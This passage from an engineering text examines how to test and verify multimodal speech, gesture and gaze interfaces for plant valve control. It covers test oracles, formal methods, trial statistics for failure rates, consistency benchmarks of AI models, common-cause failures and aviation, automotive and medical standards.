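Generating 6,000 tests is of little use without a *test oracle*, the rule or program that decides whether each test has passed. Dupuy-Chessa and colleagues could not judge the results by eye because there were too many tests, some faults involved timing that an observer could not see, and a verdict on one run did not hold for the next.

They wrote the rules into the program as assertions, statements that must be true before and after each step. The software reported an error if one was false. But running the assertions took time, which affected the results. The delay could make an event too old, causing a failure that would not happen in normal use, or it could hide a real fault.

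The study used a long temporal window to avoid false failures when an assertion ran just as the window was closing. Its results are therefore less informative about short windows, which reduce accidental pairings.

Writing a test oracle is harder still when the correct response depends on what a person meant. If a technician says "close that one" while pointing between two valves, the system may need to ask which one they mean, and engineers may disagree about how far off a valve the technician can point before it should ask.

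Even simple questions often lack a clear right answer. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) built a benchmark from questions that are easy for people but that at least one AI model had got wrong. After removing those that people found hard, they audited the remaining 251 groups of similar questions and dropped 115 because of ambiguous text or images, wrong reference answers, grading problems or variants that changed the task.

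A language model graded the answers in that benchmark. The researchers had another model audit the answers marked wrong, and it rated only 3% of them as possibly correct or defensible. The audit did not cover answers that the grader had passed, so it does not show how often the grader accepted a wrong answer, which in safety work is usually more dangerous than rejecting a correct one.

### Stating the CARE properties formally

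Engineers can make an oracle more precise by writing the CARE properties as logical rules. Bouchet and colleagues did this with a testing program called Lutess. In each test cycle, Lutess sends simulated user actions to the fusion software, records the response and checks it against rules written in the Lustre language.

The rule for equivalence requires that at least one of the two permitted inputs has occurred before the software carries out the task. The rule for redundancy has the form:

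if the task happens, then |time of input 1 − time of input 2| ≤ *N*

*N* is the length of the temporal window in test cycles, so a five-second window and a one-second cycle give *N* = 5. A further condition prevents the software from performing the task twice for the same input. The same rule applies to complementarity, because it also needs two inputs close in time. The tester has to define which inputs repeat each other and which complete each other.

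The redundancy rule catches software that closes a valve without both inputs, but software that never closes any valve would pass every test. A plant would also need a rule requiring the valve to close within a set time after both inputs arrive.

Madani and colleagues used Lutess to test Memo, a system for leaving virtual notes in real places. Purely random actions made poor tests because the simulated user stepped left as often as right and hardly got anywhere. They therefore gave actions realistic probabilities. For example, the user was likely to pick up a note that was in view.

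They also tried to place a spoken command within five cycles of a mouse click. They gave the speech a probability of 0.2 per cycle and expected it to arrive in time "very probably", but the actual chance is 1 − 0.8⁵, or about 67%. In the excerpt they print, the command arrived eight cycles later and Memo correctly did nothing. Raising the probability to 0.8 makes arrival in time almost certain. Both settings are useful because testers need inputs inside and outside the window. But with one-second cycles, the tests could not place two inputs 0.3 seconds apart, as a person easily might.

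Some researchers try to prove the properties instead of testing them. A *model checker* explores every state that a model of the software can reach, and the number of states grows very quickly with each added modality. Le, Nguyen and Parissis write in *Testing Multimodal Interactive Applications by Means of the TTT Language* that one such approach worked only for small pieces of software.

Aït-Ameur, Aït-Sadoune and colleagues, in *Vérification et validation formelles de systèmes interactifs fondées sur la preuve*, avoided the explosion of combinations by using Event-B, a method based on mathematical proof. The engineer writes a statement that must always hold, such as "a valve closes only if the spoken number matches the valve pointed at". The engineer then proves that no event, such as a new word or an expired timer, can make it false. One proof covers every combination, but it applies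 to a model of the software, so the engineer still has to show that the program matches the model.

Both methods check only what happens after recognition. Lutess sent events such as "the user said *get*" to Memo without a microphone or speech recogniser. If a technician says "nine" and the recogniser reports "five", fusion software can satisfy every rule and still close the wrong valve. Formal methods can therefore remove faults like those found in Grenoble, but the recognisers need other kinds of testing.

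### What learned components change

Engineers can write down what handwritten fusion rules should do with each input, but they cannot do this fully for a component that learns from examples. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA, 2026) describes this as one way AI differs from conventional software. A requirement might read "the system shall recognise a pointing hand", but nobody can list every image that counts as one. The training data partly stands in for the specification, and if it contains no gloved hands, engineers will not find that gap by reading the written requirements.

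An omni-modal model also has no separate recogniser for each modality. The Grenoble team's recognisers were separate programs, so the team could send events straight to the fusion software. With an omni-modal model, engineers have to record or synthesise sound and images for every test. They can blank out one input to see whether the answer changes, but this also changes the test, and the model's choice between conflicting inputs may depend on something as minor as their order.

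Model updates also complicate verification, because test results apply only to the version tested. While Kelly and colleagues were preparing their benchmark, Google retired Gemini 3.5 Flash and routed requests for it to Gemini 3.6 Flash. A plant that had tested its assistant on the older model could have ended up running the newer one without changing its own software.

In *Measuring Agents in Production*, Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2026) interviewed 20 teams that build AI agents and found that new models could break working systems, so some teams kept old ones running. Three-quarters of the teams had no formal benchmark and relied on methods such as expert feedback, which may catch a common fault but not one that occurs once in 10,000 commands. A plant can avoid unexpected updates by running a fixed copy of an open-weight model, but it then has to decide when an improvement is worth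 repeating the tests.

### How many clean trials are enough

When engineers cannot prove how a component behaves, they can estimate how often it fails. Suppose an interface handles *N* independent commands without a failure. If its true failure rate were *p*, the chance of such a clean run would be (1 − *p*)^*N*. Setting this to 5% gives the highest failure rate that is still plausible at 95% confidence:

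*p* ≈ 3/*N*

After 300 clean trials, the plant can rule out a failure rate above about 1 in 100. Ruling out a rate above 1 in 10,000 takes about 30,000 clean trials. A single failure in those 30,000 raises the upper limit on the failure rate to about 1.6 in 10,000, and the plant would then need about 47,000 trials in total, with no further failures, to meet its target.

At 200 commands a shift, 30,000 trials take 150 shifts. The target is not very strict, because a failure rate of 1 in 10,000 would still mean one failure every 50 shifts on average.

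The calculation also assumes that the trials resemble real use. If alarms sound during 1% of commands, a realistic set of 30,000 trials includes only 300 with an alarm. Even if all 300 succeed, the failure rate during alarms could be as high as 1%. To show a failure rate below 1 in 10,000 for each of the 20 conditions, the plant would need up to 600,000 trials. For all 625 combinations, it would need nearly 19 million.

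Replaying one recording 30,000 times does not count as 30,000 independent trials. After a model update, the plant also needs to justify counting the old trials, because the new model might fail on commands that the old one handled correctly.

### Being right once and being right every time

*Humanity's First Exam* shows how far accuracy on a single try can differ from consistency. The benchmark has 544 questions in 136 groups of four, and each group tests the same skill with different names, wording or pictures. Kelly and colleagues asked 18 models each question six times. From the results, they estimated how often a model would answer all four questions in a group correctly four times each, for a total of 16 correct answers.

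| Model | Correct on a single try | All 16 answers correct |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 92.4% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6% | 80.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4% | 73.7% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.2% | 63.0% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 68.7% | 18.6% |

The five most consistent models were each right at least 95% of the time on a single try, but they averaged 85.8% when all 16 answers had to be right. A small difference in single-try accuracy can come with a large difference in consistency. Claude Opus 5.5 was 6.6 percentage points behind GPT-6.2 Astra on single tries and 29.4 points behind when all 16 answers had to be right.

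GPT-6.2 Astra answered 97.8% of questions correctly on one try and gave four correct answers to the same question 97.5% of the time. If its errors had been independent, it would have got all 16 tries at a question right only about 70% of the time. It did much better because its errors clustered on particular questions. Repeating a question to a model like this therefore reveals little, so testers need new cases.

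Success on one question did not reliably predict success on similar ones. Among the 12 most consistent models, most groups of four similar questions with a failure had just one problem question, and the model answered the other three correctly on all six tries. This is a problem for any test plan built on a table of conditions, because such a plan uses one test with a glove to represent all gloves, and a model might handle three pairs but fail with the fourth.

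Questions with images were less reliable than text-only ones. The nine most consistent models got all 16 answers right in 83% to 97% of text-only groups, but in only 64% to 89% of groups with images. The two sets contain different tasks, so this comparison does not measure the effect of adding an image to a question. But these kinds of errors matter in a plant. Visual mistakes caused 73% of wrong answers, most often a misjudged position, direction or path. Another recurring problem was partly hidden or overlapping objects, which are common in pipe racks.

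Giving Gemini 4 Carbon more time to reason would not make it much more consistent on vision tasks. When Kelly and colleagues reduced its reasoning effort from high to low, its consistency fell from 97.5% to 55.1% on mathematical and rule-following tasks, but only from 69.9% to 66.8% on vision tasks.

The benchmark does not give failure rates for real products. It uses questions selected because they had caused trouble, and it does not test speech or live video. People also make mistakes on it, and an individual person answered 90.8% of the original questions in the final groups correctly. But a model that usually names the right valve can still fail repeatedly on one view of the rack, and a single accuracy figure would not show that.

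### Failures that channels share

In the earlier example, accepting either of two inputs cut missed commands from 5% to 0.25%, provided that the two recognisers failed independently.

Suppose a tenth of each channel's misses have a shared cause, such as an overloaded computer that handles both. This *common-cause failure* makes both channels miss the same 0.5% of commands. Each channel's remaining misses, 4.5% of commands, are independent of the other's, so they coincide on 0.045 × 0.045, or about 0.20%, of commands. The total is 0.70%, nearly three times the figure for fully independent channels.

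Adding a third channel with the same weakness would help very little. If the channels failed independently, a third would cut the rate at which all of them fail together from 0.25% to about 0.01%. But if a single cause could disable all three, the rate would fall only from 0.70% to 0.51%. The plant would do better to move an existing channel to a separate computer.

Shared causes of failure are easy to overlook because the modalities look different to the user. Pointing and gaze may depend on the same camera, which steam can fog. All four modalities may take their timestamps from the same clock. An emergency can affect every channel at once. For example, alarms may drown out speech while a hurried technician points carelessly.

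Testing each channel separately cannot show whether their failures share a cause, so engineers have to test the channels together. But both channels rarely miss the same command. In 300 commands, engineers could expect about two such misses if the failures share a cause and about one if they don't, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Deliberately cutting the power, delaying the clock or fogging the camera reveals more than waiting for these faults to occur.

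A second AI model is not a fully independent check either. Kelly and colleagues found that models from different companies often failed on the same question. In one group of four spatial questions, 15 of the 18 models failed on the same question, which accounted for 78 wrong or missing answers, compared with 11 for the other three combined.

### What regulators and standards ask for

EASA has the most specific guidance on the modalities themselves. Issue 2 of its Concept Paper on machine learning, published in March 2024, sets 16 objectives for speech, gesture and multimodal interaction in aviation. For spoken language, the system should acknowledge what the user wants, and detect and resolve possible misunderstandings. It should also avoid interrupting other conversations, which matters in a cockpit, where pilots talk to air traffic control.

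A gesture interface should ignore movements the user did not intend as commands, and give feedback on the gestures it accepts. EASA advises developers not to require gestures when the user's hands are busy, and to provide a way to cancel gestures. Opposite commands should have opposite gestures, such as pointing up to climb and down to descend.

The objectives also cover what happens when a modality fails. A speech system should monitor how well the dialogue is going, and users should be able to switch to another modality. EASA considers a mute button insufficient because the information still has to reach the user. When speech stops, the system should offer another method and confirm that it works.

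Most of these objectives are sensible, but they are hard to turn into tests. EASA asks for a system that can disregard unintentional gestures but sets no limit on how many the system may accept by mistake. *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* (2026) notes that the wider guidance also does not specify the tools and processes for meeting its objectives.

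EASA's objective that systems automatically adapt the modality to the user's state, including workload and stress, could make verification harder. If an interface can switch among three arrangements of its modalities, engineers have to test up to 1,875 combinations instead of 625, as well as the transitions between arrangements. They also have to verify the workload detector, and such detectors often perform poorly on new people. EASA limits the risk by suggesting that the system first propose the change and let the user override it.

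The Concept Paper is guidance, not law, and its second issue left systems based on large language models for later. A proposed third issue, which EASA (2026) opened for comment until 12 August, adds reinforcement learning, symbolic AI and systems that may operate with no user present. In November 2025, EASA proposed detailed specifications on AI trustworthiness in response to the EU's AI Act.

For cars, ISO 21448 covers hazards that arise when nothing has broken, such as a camera performing poorly in low sun, and misuse that the manufacturer could reasonably foresee. Developers sort driving scenarios by whether they are hazardous and whether they have been identified, then try to reduce the known hazards and look for unknown ones. A table of conditions helps with known hazards, but it cannot include a combination nobody has thought of. The standard is mainly for driver assistance, emergency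 intervention and automated driving, so it would matter more for an assistant that can trigger a lane change than for one that finds restaurants.

ISO/PAS 8800, published in 2024, adds guidance for AI components in road vehicles. It covers safety requirements, training and test data, the argument that the component is safe enough, and monitoring after release. Neither document lists speech, gesture and gaze combinations that every manufacturer must test.

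Medical device rules focus on the user. Under the international standard IEC 62366-1, manufacturers identify how people could cause harm by using a device wrongly, improve the interface during design and then evaluate the final version. The US Food and Drug Administration's 2016 guidance recommends at least 15 participants from each distinct user group in the final test. If all 15 complete a task without a dangerous error, the true error rate could still be as high as 18%. The test helps manufacturers find out why people make mistakes, but they need other evidence to show that mistakes are rare.

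### When redundancy and restrictions make it easier

Defenders of multimodal interfaces can reply that adding a channel may reduce the amount of testing. Suppose a plant wants false valve closures to occur in fewer than 1 in 10,000 opportunities. With speech alone, it would need about 30,000 clean trials, meaning trials with no false trigger. If the valve closes only when a spoken command and a touch confirmation agree, and their false triggers are independent, each channel needs a false-trigger rate below 1 in 100. With 300 clean trials per channel, or 600 in total, the plant can be at least 90% confident that both rates are below that limit.

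That large saving depends entirely on the channels failing independently. If a tenth of each channel's false triggers had a shared cause, the combined rate could be about 1 in 925, nearly 11 times the target. The argument is strongest when the channels use different sensors, computers and software, and when engineers have tried to make them fail together. It is weak when one omni-modal model interprets both inputs.

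Restricting the operating conditions can also help. If the plant allows only three conditions for each modality, the number of combinations falls from 625 to 81. EASA expects developers to declare the conditions in which an AI system will operate and provide evidence that it works in them. The plant then needs a reliable way to detect when those conditions no longer hold. A sound meter can switch off speech control when the room gets too loud, but it is harder for software to detect an accent outside the tested range.

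If the restriction rules out alarms, steam and several people talking, the technician will have to use the manual controls in many emergencies. Sometimes it is better to leave a modality out. Liu, Zhang and colleagues recommend deciding at the planning stage whether several modalities offer a real advantage over one, and later measuring what each contributes. If gaze hardly improves the choice of valve, designers can remove it and cut the 625 combinations to 125.

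The safety case is easiest when a simple, separate device can block a dangerous action whatever the AI does. For example, an interlock that keeps a valve open while a pump is running has only four cases to test, because the pump is either on or off and the command to close the valve is either present or absent. The interlock still needs a reliable pump sensor, and it cannot detect that the technician meant a different valve. EASA applies similar reasoning in aviation organisations, where an AI tool may not need formal qualification if something else fully and independently verifies its output.
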